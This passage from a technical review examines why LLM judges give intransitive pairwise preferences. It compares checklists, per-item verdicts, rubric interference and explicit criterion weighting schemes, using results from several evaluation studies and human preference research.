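Xu and colleagues tested whether a checklist would make GPT-4-Turbo's preferences more transitive on their most closely matched trio of models. For each of the 805 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo first wrote a list of yes/no questions about what a good answer should contain. It then read the list before each comparison but still gave only one overall verdict. The researchers combined the checklist with two other changes to the prompt, step-by-step reasoning and permission to declare a tie:

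| Prompt | All violations | Violations without the tie band | Violations where order never changed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 68 | 23 | 1 of 217 |
| Checklist | 64 | 23 | 0 of 227 |
| Reasoning | 153 | 47 | 1 of 301 |
| Reasoning and checklist | 177 | 52 | 5 of 268 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 144 | 92 | 5 of 210 |
| Reasoning and checklist, ties allowed | 193 | 139 | 10 of 181 |

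The checklist on its own reduced violations from 68 to 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance. True cycles stayed at 23. When the judge reasoned first, adding the checklist increased violations. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's own criteria may then conflict with those on the list.

Reasoning more than doubled the violations, but it may not have made the judge's preferences more cyclic. A judge that has just argued for an answer usually puts almost all its probability on that answer, so each of its four votes on a pair is probably close to 0 or 1. If the votes split two against two, they average about one half. With the tie band, that counts as a tie, and without it, tiny differences decide the winner. Split votes could therefore increase the number of violations with or without the band.

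Xu and colleagues conclude that allowing ties also increases violations, but this depends on how they count them. Without the tie band, violations rose from 47 to 92, or from 52 to 139 with the checklist. With the band, they fell slightly in one case and rose slightly in the other. A judge that can declare a tie may produce an average of exactly one half, which is a tie even without the band, so the 92 and 139 probably include contradictions involving ties as well as true cycles.

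The last column of the table is the most relevant to criteria because it excludes violations that position bias could explain. Reasoning with a checklist, the prompt most likely to make a judge go through the criteria one by one, produced 5 such violations among 268 instructions, compared with 1 among 301 for reasoning alone. Comparing one criterion at a time would cause a difference in this direction, but the counts are too small to rule out chance.

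### One item at a time

*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares overall verdicts with separate calls for each checklist item. The researchers used 100 requests from WildChecklists, a collection of real user requests, each with its own checklist written by a language model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote several responses to each request, and Qwen3-14B judged them in pairs. The judge either read the whole checklist and gave one score for how much better the first response was, or gave a separate score for each item. The researchers averaged repeated scores across both orders of presenting the responses.

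Judging one item at a time reduced the share of cases that contained a cycle and the share in which no response was preferred to all the others. But neither problem disappeared, and with enough responses per request, cycles were frequent under both methods.

For the separate calls, Zhang and colleagues looked for cycles on each item, then averaged the results over items and requests. They did not check whether preferences cycled once the items' verdicts were combined. Take the answers A (1, 2, 3), B (2, 3, 1) and C (3, 1, 2) from the example of counting criteria. A judge could rank them perfectly on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the measure would record no cycles, but counting the criteria won would still produce one. Conversely, a cycle on one item may vanish in the combined verdict if the other items clearly favour one response. The experiment therefore shows that verdicts on single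 items cycle less often than overall verdicts, but not that overall verdicts built from them would also cycle less often.

Narrow items may also reduce cycles by producing more ties. Two responses that both satisfy a checklist item should tie on it, and a tie can't be part of a cycle in which each response beats the next. Ties can't explain the whole improvement, because they also make it harder for one response to beat all the others, and such winners became more common.

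The cycles that remained within items could come from the judge trading one consideration off against another. Even when the judge scored a single item, Zhang and colleagues also told it to consider whether each response did what the user asked, stayed on topic and had a suitable tone. But noise is a simpler explanation, as it was for Gupta and Kumar's judges, because responses from the same model are often close in quality.

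Zhang and colleagues designed their training method, PROSPER, to work even when some cycles remain. In a three-way cycle, every response loses to one of the others, but a model that gives each response a third of the time wins half of its comparisons against any of them. A model can therefore be trained to do as well as possible against its toughest rival, even if no single response is best. PROSPER extends this idea to checklists. For each request, it finds the item on which the model does worst against responses from the original model, giving extra weight to the responses that are hardest to beat. Training then makes responses that do well on that item more likely. Because each update uses only one item per request, the method doesn't need a formula for combining items.

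A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 49.2 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 44.2 for a version trained on overall verdicts. On AlpacaEval the two were almost equal, at 55.4 and 55.3. Judging items separately may therefore help in training, but these scores can't show whether better handling of cycles was the reason.

### Criteria that change with the pair

Separate calls might help partly because a judge comparing whole answers can use different criteria for different pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls this "situational preference". For example, a judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. Each verdict would be reasonable, but together they would form a cycle. The cycle could also be completely stable, because the pair determines which criterion the judge uses.

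To test this explanation, the researchers had judges write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. The share of pairs on which swapping the answers changed the verdict fell by 16.1%. The smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. The researchers conclude that judges have situational preferences and that a fixed rubric substantially reduces them.

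The second score mostly measures sensitivity to the order of the answers, rather than cycles. Each question has six answers, which form 15 pairs, and the score counts the verdicts from both orders separately. If swapping two answers changes the verdict, no ranking can agree with both verdicts, so that pair adds at least 1 to the score. On the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 25.0% of pairs, which accounts for at least 3.75 of its score of 4.08. Across all thirteen judges, the minimum share of the score due to these changes ranges from 89% to 98% on the same questions.

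If the rubric had reduced order changes by 16.1% and changed nothing else, the second score should have fallen by about 14% to 16%, but it fell by less. Unless the judges in the rubric test were very different from the rest, these figures are not evidence that a fixed rubric made cycles rarer.

The score mostly measures how sensitive verdicts are to order, which helps explain why studies seem to disagree about reasoning. In this study, removing the judge's written explanation generally made its verdicts less consistent, whereas Xu and colleagues found more violations when the judge reasoned first. But they also found that reasoning made verdicts less sensitive to order, so it could improve the score even as cycles become more common.

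A fixed rubric also doesn't determine how the judge combines the criteria. For example, a judge that follows a lexicographic semiorder applies the same criteria to every pair, but its preferences can still cycle. Judging each item in a separate call prevents this, although a judge might still interpret an item such as "clear" differently for different pairs.

### When one item affects another

Joint item verdicts need only one call, but the judge's verdict on an item can depend on which other items are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference". In its experiments, four open-weight models judged single answers, first with separate calls and then with joint item verdicts. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with pass/fail items, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of items, but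 all of its verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. The second figure is roughly what the first implies, since ten items that each had an independent 89% chance of matching would all match about 30% of the time.

Interference increased with the number of items. On ResearchQA, which grades answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4 on each item, Qwen3-32B's joint verdicts differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two items and 0.36 points with eight. Changing the order of the items or adding irrelevant ones from other conversations also changed verdicts. In one example from another dataset, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for factual support when it judged that item alone, but 2 when it judged three items together. Its mark for comprehension rose from 3 to 4.

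Some of the interference may be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The researchers rule out random variation because the judges gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when given the same prompt again. This is weaker evidence if those runs, like the main tests, always used the most likely next word, because they would then agree even on borderline verdicts, which almost any change to the prompt could reverse.

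Interference can't cause a cycle if the judge scores each answer once, on its own, with the same rubric in the same order, because each answer then has only one score. Cycles become possible when the items or their order change between calls, or when the judge compares answers in pairs.

In pairwise judging, a large lead on one item might influence the verdicts on the others. In the A, B, C example, A is 2 points ahead of B on brevity and 1 point behind on both accuracy and clarity. If the lead on brevity influenced the judge enough, A might win on all three items. In the same way, B's lead on clarity would let it beat C on every item, and C's lead on accuracy would let it beat A. The judge's preferences would then cycle on every item, even though the scores on each item are transitive. Separate calls should make this less likely, but the judge still reads both answers in full, so a halo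 effect could remain. This is a conjecture, because the interference study did not compare answers in pairs.

Separate calls don't always give more accurate verdicts either. The researchers used GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench as a reference:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate calls | Agreement with GPT-4.1, joint item verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
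| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |

The two smaller models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw all the items together, and the researchers acknowledge that related items can sometimes provide useful context. They also trained a model to make its joint verdicts resemble its own separate ones, which achieved most of the independence of separate calls with less compute. For Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA, this training raised the share of answers whose joint and separate verdicts fully matched from 22% to 59%.

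### People who think about features

Experiments on people seem to point the other way. Son (2005), in *Holistic versus Analytical Processing in Preference Transitivity*, reports four experiments in which people chose between products in pairs. Their choices were more transitive when they:

- thought of three people who would like each product, rather than three of its features
- considered why they would buy each product, rather than how they would use it
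- chose for the distant future rather than the near future
- had first done an unrelated task that directed their attention to the whole of an image rather than its parts

Son concludes that people's preferences are more transitive when they think about options as wholes. The fourth result is probably the least reliable, because many priming effects from that period have failed to replicate.

Sleboda and Sokolowska (2017), in *Measurements of Rationality*, found a similar pattern without trying to change how people think. They designed choices between options with several attributes so that each choice would reveal the person's strategy. People who evaluated one option at a time had highly transitive preferences. Those who compared options attribute by attribute tended to score lower on a test of reflective thinking and on a questionnaire about enjoying hard problems. Higher scores on both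 predicted more transitive preferences. The difference in transitivity may therefore come from how carefully people think as well as from their strategy.

These findings don't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result, because the people in both studies had to choose a whole option. Someone who thinks about a product's features still has to combine them to choose, and may give weight to different features in different pairs. The closest AI equivalent is a judge that reads a checklist and gives one overall verdict. Xu and colleagues' results for reasoning with a checklist are compatible with the human pattern but too noisy to confirm it.

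A judge that considers one rubric item per call has a much easier task, like a person who only has to say which of two suitcases is lighter. People's answers should be transitive, apart from errors on suitcases of nearly equal weight. The human studies therefore give no reason to expect more cycles within single items, but they do give reason to worry about the next step, when someone has to combine verdicts on weight, price and durability to choose a suitcase.

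## Explicit criterion weights

The usual way to combine several criteria is to multiply each score by its criterion's weight and add up the results. Preferences based on these weighted totals can't cycle if the judge scores each answer separately and a program does the arithmetic with fixed weights. Applying the same weights to pairwise verdicts can still produce cycles.

### Why weighted totals can't cycle

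Suppose a judge scores each answer separately on n criteria, and the developer keeps the scores. Let a_k be answer A's score on criterion k, and let w_k be the weight of that criterion. A's total is

V(A) = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + … + w_na_n

The program prefers whichever answer has the higher total. Each answer therefore has one fixed value, which is enough to rule out cycles. Working through the criteria one at a time shows what this depends on. Criterion k contributes w_k(a_k − b_k) to A's lead over B, and around a loop of three answers its contributions are

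w_k(a_k − b_k) + w_k(b_k − c_k) + w_k(c_k − a_k) = 0

This holds for every criterion, so the three leads cancel out and can't all be positive. The same cancellation rules out longer cycles.

Suppose a judge scores three answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, giving A (1, 2, 3), B (2, 3, 1) and C (3, 1, 2). With weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, their totals are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so the ranking is C, B, A. Other weights may give another ranking or a tie, but never a cycle.

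### Three ways to lose the guarantee

The cancellation requires each w_k to stay the same in all three comparisons. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 0.50 to whichever criterion separates two answers most, and 0.25 to each of the others. A leads B by 2 points on brevity and trails by 1 point on accuracy and clarity, so its weighted lead is

0.50 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = +0.5

B leads C by the same margin because of clarity, and C leads A by the same margin because of accuracy. The preferences cycle even though no score has changed.

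A program can also make this mistake if it rescales the scores within each pair, so that the better answer on each criterion gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. This discards the size of each lead, so the total becomes a weighted count of the criteria won. Rescaling across the whole set of answers is safer because every pair then uses the same scale. Adding another answer could still change that scale and reorder the existing answers.

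The cancellation also requires each answer's scores to stay the same across comparisons. If the judge scores the answers afresh for every comparison, repeating the comparisons may not remove a cycle. Suppose the totals of A, B and C vary from run to run as the portfolios' payoffs (in millions) do in Butler and Pogrebna's broker example. The majority choices then form a cycle, and more runs would only confirm it. If the developer instead averaged each answer's totals over many runs, all three averages would be close to 3. Any small differences between them would give a transitive ranking, as long as the developer used the same averages for every comparison.

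Finally, the judge has to base its verdict on the weighted sum. A prompt can specify that accuracy counts for 40%, but the judge may not apply that weight, or may apply it to only some pairs. An experiment by Cao and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the reference labels for each dataset, then estimated how much weight each judge gave to different attributes. The rubric brought three judges' weights closer to the weights that best fitted the labels. Qwen3.5-4B's weights moved further away, even though its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 66.8%. This shows that a judge's verdicts can improve without its weights becoming the intended ones, but it doesn't show that judges ignore numerical weights, because the rubrics didn't include any.

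Reasoning models may be more reliable at following a stated rule. Pan and colleagues had two of them compare real responses on three criteria and give a verdict, under a rule that forbade trading one criterion off against another. A program then computed the verdict that the rule required from each model's own comparisons. It changed 7 of Qwen3-8B's 1,399 valid verdicts and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. Applying weights is harder than following this rule, but the arithmetic takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to leave it to the judge.

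### Weighting verdicts instead of scores

Suppose the judge says only which answer is better on each criterion, and the program adds up the weights of the criteria that each answer wins. With the same answers and weights as before, the unweighted cycle remains:

| Comparison | Criteria the first answer wins | Weight for the first answer | Weight for the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | Accuracy, clarity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
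| C against B | Accuracy, brevity | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A against C | Clarity, brevity | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Each winner is ahead on two criteria, and any two criteria outweigh the third, as they do whenever all three weights are below one half. Unlike the verdicts, the weighted totals depend on the size of each lead. They put C ahead of A because C leads by 2 points on accuracy, while A leads by only 1 point each on clarity and brevity.

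If accuracy's weight is above one half, the cycle disappears, but only because accuracy decides every comparison. The ranking is C, B, A, and clarity and brevity matter only between equally accurate answers. At exactly one half, C beats B and B beats A, but A and C tie, so the preferences are still inconsistent.

Zhang and colleagues warn that combining checklist results into a single score, using weights from a language model, can lead to intransitive preferences. This can happen if the results are pairwise verdicts on items with more than two grades. But if each response has its own stored score on each item and all responses to a prompt share the same weights, preferences based on the weighted total can't cycle, whoever chose the weights.

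### Where weights come from

Weighting all criteria equally is the simplest choice, but it can let several trivial criteria outweigh an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One response correctly says Paris. Another names the wrong city but scores higher because it passes more items by including a heading and a friendly closing. Equal weights can also reward the same quality several times if the rubric's items overlap.

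Experts can set the weights, as they did for HealthBench, but this is expensive and hard to do for every new prompt. A developer can instead ask a language model to assign a number or a broad level of importance to every criterion in the rubric. The developer can also learn the weights from examples of the verdicts they want.

Cao and colleagues give a reason not to let the judge weight the criteria. Pairs of judges in their study agreed on 88.2% of attribute comparisons but only 74.0% of overall preferences. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. This last figure excludes two judges with severe position bias, and comparisons where either judge's answer changed with the order of the options. In a small study of 23 selected cases, seven people showed a similar gap, with 92.3% agreement on attributes and 62.1% overall.

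Agreement was lower than these averages on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. But the judges also seemed to have different priorities. When Cao and colleagues used one shared set of attribute comparisons to fit weights to each judge's overall preferences, the weights still differed substantially between judges.

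They then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With the six attributes from the rubric experiment, learned weights beat the rubric for three of the four judges and were almost level with it for the fourth. But these weights apply to pairwise verdicts, so better agreement with the labels doesn't rule out cycles.

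### Weights from pairwise importance judgments

Yang and colleagues derive weights by asking a model which of two criteria matters more for a given prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Ask about every pair of criteria in both orders, and accept a preference only if the two answers agree.
2. Record the results in a matrix M. If criterion i matters more than criterion j, m_ij is a fixed number α, such as 2, and m_ji is 1/α. If neither matters more, both are 1.
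3. Find weights whose ratios match these entries as closely as possible, so that m_ij is close to w_i/w_j.
4. If the judgments are too inconsistent, ask about every pair again, showing the model its earlier judgments and reasons. Keep the new matrix only if it is more consistent.

For the third step, they use a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. If the ratios matched exactly for n criteria, multiplying M by the list of weights would give the same list multiplied by n. When no exact match exists, the method uses the principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights that satisfies

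Mw = λw

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of M. λ equals n if the judgments are perfectly consistent and is greater otherwise, so (λ − n)/(n − 1) measures inconsistency. With α = 2, two sets of judgments about three criteria give:

| Judgments | Weights for accuracy, clarity, brevity | λ | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over clarity, clarity over brevity, accuracy over brevity | 0.49, 0.31, 0.20 | 3.05 | 0.03 |
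| Accuracy over clarity, clarity over brevity, brevity over accuracy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.50 | 0.25 |

The first set is transitive but not perfectly consistent. If accuracy matters twice as much as clarity, and clarity twice as much as brevity, accuracy should matter four times as much as brevity, but the matrix entry can only be 2. Yang and colleagues prove that the weights are still in the right order whenever the judgments are transitive.

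The second set of judgments forms a cycle among the criteria, so the method weights the criteria equally. Preferences among answers still can't cycle, because the same weights apply to every answer. However, the weights no longer reflect any of the model's three judgments.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks with known preferences between pairs of responses. GPT-4.1 judged the importance of the criteria, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite decided whether each response met each one. Only the weights differed between methods:

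| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights GPT-4.1 assigned directly | Importance judgments, no second round | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 75.8% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 76.2% |

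The full method beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, while weights that GPT-4.1 assigned directly hardly helped. Yang and colleagues chose α and the second-round threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results. But the method's average over four benchmarks was higher than the best competing method's at every α they tried from 2 up.

The weights also helped when the scores served as rewards in training. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with the new method. Qwen3-4B's rose from 42.1% to 43.7% with equal weights and to 46.4% with the new method.

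Yang and colleagues didn't measure cycles among responses, and their scoring rules them out as long as each response keeps its pass/fail results. They don't report how often the importance judgments were inconsistent, so it is unclear how many contradictions the second round resolved. Long rubrics require many calls, with ten criteria taking 90 per round. With GPT-4.1, the method used an average of about 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens per prompt, depending on the benchmark. But it runs only once per prompt, however many responses are scored.

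### Allowing a range of weights

A developer may know that accuracy matters most without being able to say whether its weight should be 0.40 or 0.50. Pan and colleagues therefore define the admissible weights as all the weightings that the rubric allows. For each pair of answers, a program finds the first answer's smallest and largest weighted lead over the second across these weightings. If both leads are above zero, the first answer wins, and if both are below zero, the second wins. Otherwise the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

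Suppose accuracy's weight can be anything from 0.40 to 0.50, clarity's and brevity's can each be anything from 0.20 to 0.40, and the three must add up to 1. For the rotating answers, the intervals are:

| Comparison | Lead of the first answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | +0.2 to +0.5 | C |
| B against A | −0.2 to +0.4 | None |
| C against B | −0.2 to +0.4 | None |

With separate scores, this rule can't cycle. If x's total is higher than y's and y's is higher than z's under every admissible weighting, then x's total is also higher than z's under every admissible weighting. The resulting ranking is transitive but incomplete. Here, it puts C above A but doesn't determine where B belongs.

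The developer shouldn't record these missing verdicts as ties. If B were recorded as tied with both A and C, C's win over A would count as a violation of transitivity under the definitions that Xu and colleagues and *TrustJudge* use. The verdicts are missing because some admissible weightings put B first and others put it last, which isn't an inconsistency.

### What a range of weights decides in practice

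Pan and colleagues applied their rule to HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared language models on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The criteria were task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety. No AI judge took part. The table compares four rules on 30,425 comparisons. Disagreement is the share of a rule's decisions that went against the person's overall choice, leaving out cases where the person called a tie:

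| Rule | Comparisons decided | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Winner is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none | 78.0% | 0.9% |
| Every weight is between 0.20 and 0.40 | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Every weight is at least 0.10, with a maximum of 0.55 for safety and 0.40 for the others | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Equal weights, with any lead enough to win | 87.8% | 1.9% |

Allowing weights from 0.20 to 0.40 added 756 decisions to those made by the first rule, all in cases where one model was ahead on three criteria and behind on the fourth. These decisions disagreed with people's overall choices 3.9% of the time. The third rule dropped the 238 of them in which only safety favoured the other model, because it allows safety a weight of 0.55, which is enough to outweigh the other three criteria together.

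Equal weights decided many more comparisons, but the extra decisions were less reliable. Among comparisons where people chose a winner, equal weights decided about 2,000 more than the second rule did, and 13% of these extra decisions went against the person's choice. A developer who can send difficult cases to human reviewers might therefore prefer a range of weights.

HUMAINE records only which model was better on each criterion, so the proof for separate scores doesn't apply, and the rule can still cycle. Suppose four criteria rank four models as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A beats B on three criteria, B beats C on three, C beats D on three, and D beats A on three. If every weight is between 0.20 and 0.40, any three criteria outweigh the fourth, so every admissible weighting produces this cycle. Pan and colleagues don't report checking for cycles like this.

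They also tried to infer weights from people's choices in MultiPref, where four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then overall. For each of 80 people, they took up to four early comparisons in which the criteria conflicted. Each overall choice ruled out the weights that would have favoured the other response. Some weights remained for 78 people, but no fixed weights could explain the choices of the other two.

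The inferred weights settled another 110 of 4,847 later comparisons. In the 106 of these where the person had chosen a winner, the weights favored the other response 15% of the time. Using up to eight comparisons per person settled fewer extra comparisons and made four people's choices impossible to explain. A few choices are therefore a weak basis for inferring how someone weighs criteria.

### Ties and wrong weights

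One drawback of separate scores is that answers can tie. Three equally weighted pass/fail items allow only four different totals. Weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 allow eight, one for each combination of passes, but two answers that pass the same items still tie even if one is clearly better written.

Coarse scores can also contradict the judge's direct comparisons. *TrustJudge* measures how often this happens on a five-point scale. It counts a conflict when the higher-scored answer loses or only ties in a direct comparison, and when one of two answers with equal scores wins. The judges are older models:

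| Judge | Conflicts with whole-number scores | Conflicts with finer scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

To get the finer scores, the researchers asked for a score out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. Suppose a judge scoring two answers out of 5 has a 55% chance of giving the first a 4 and a 45% chance of giving it a 5, while the second has a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.45 and 3.55.

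*TrustJudge* doesn't separate reversals from cases involving ties, so the table can't show how often the lower-scored answer won. Some conflict is also unavoidable, because if a judge's direct comparisons form a cycle, any set of scores must contradict at least one of them. But true cycles are far too rare to explain most of these conflicts.

A developer can reduce ties by using finer scores, but wrong weights are harder to notice because they don't produce contradictions. Suppose one answer passes only on accuracy and another passes only on clarity and brevity. With the transitive importance judgments from the earlier example and α = 2, accuracy has a weight of 0.493, so the second answer wins by 0.507 to 0.493. With α = 3, accuracy's weight rises to 0.58, and the first answer wins by 0.58 to 0.42. Both values of α give transitive rankings, and a developer can't tell from the importance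 judgments alone which value is right.

The scores can also be unsuitable, as when other people's ratings are used to predict one person's choices. Pan and colleagues predicted people's overall choices in MultiPref using the rule that the winner must be ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. On 2,707 comparisons, predictions from a person's own ratings of the criteria were wrong 0.6% of the time. With the average of three other people's ratings instead, they were wrong 28.8% of the time.
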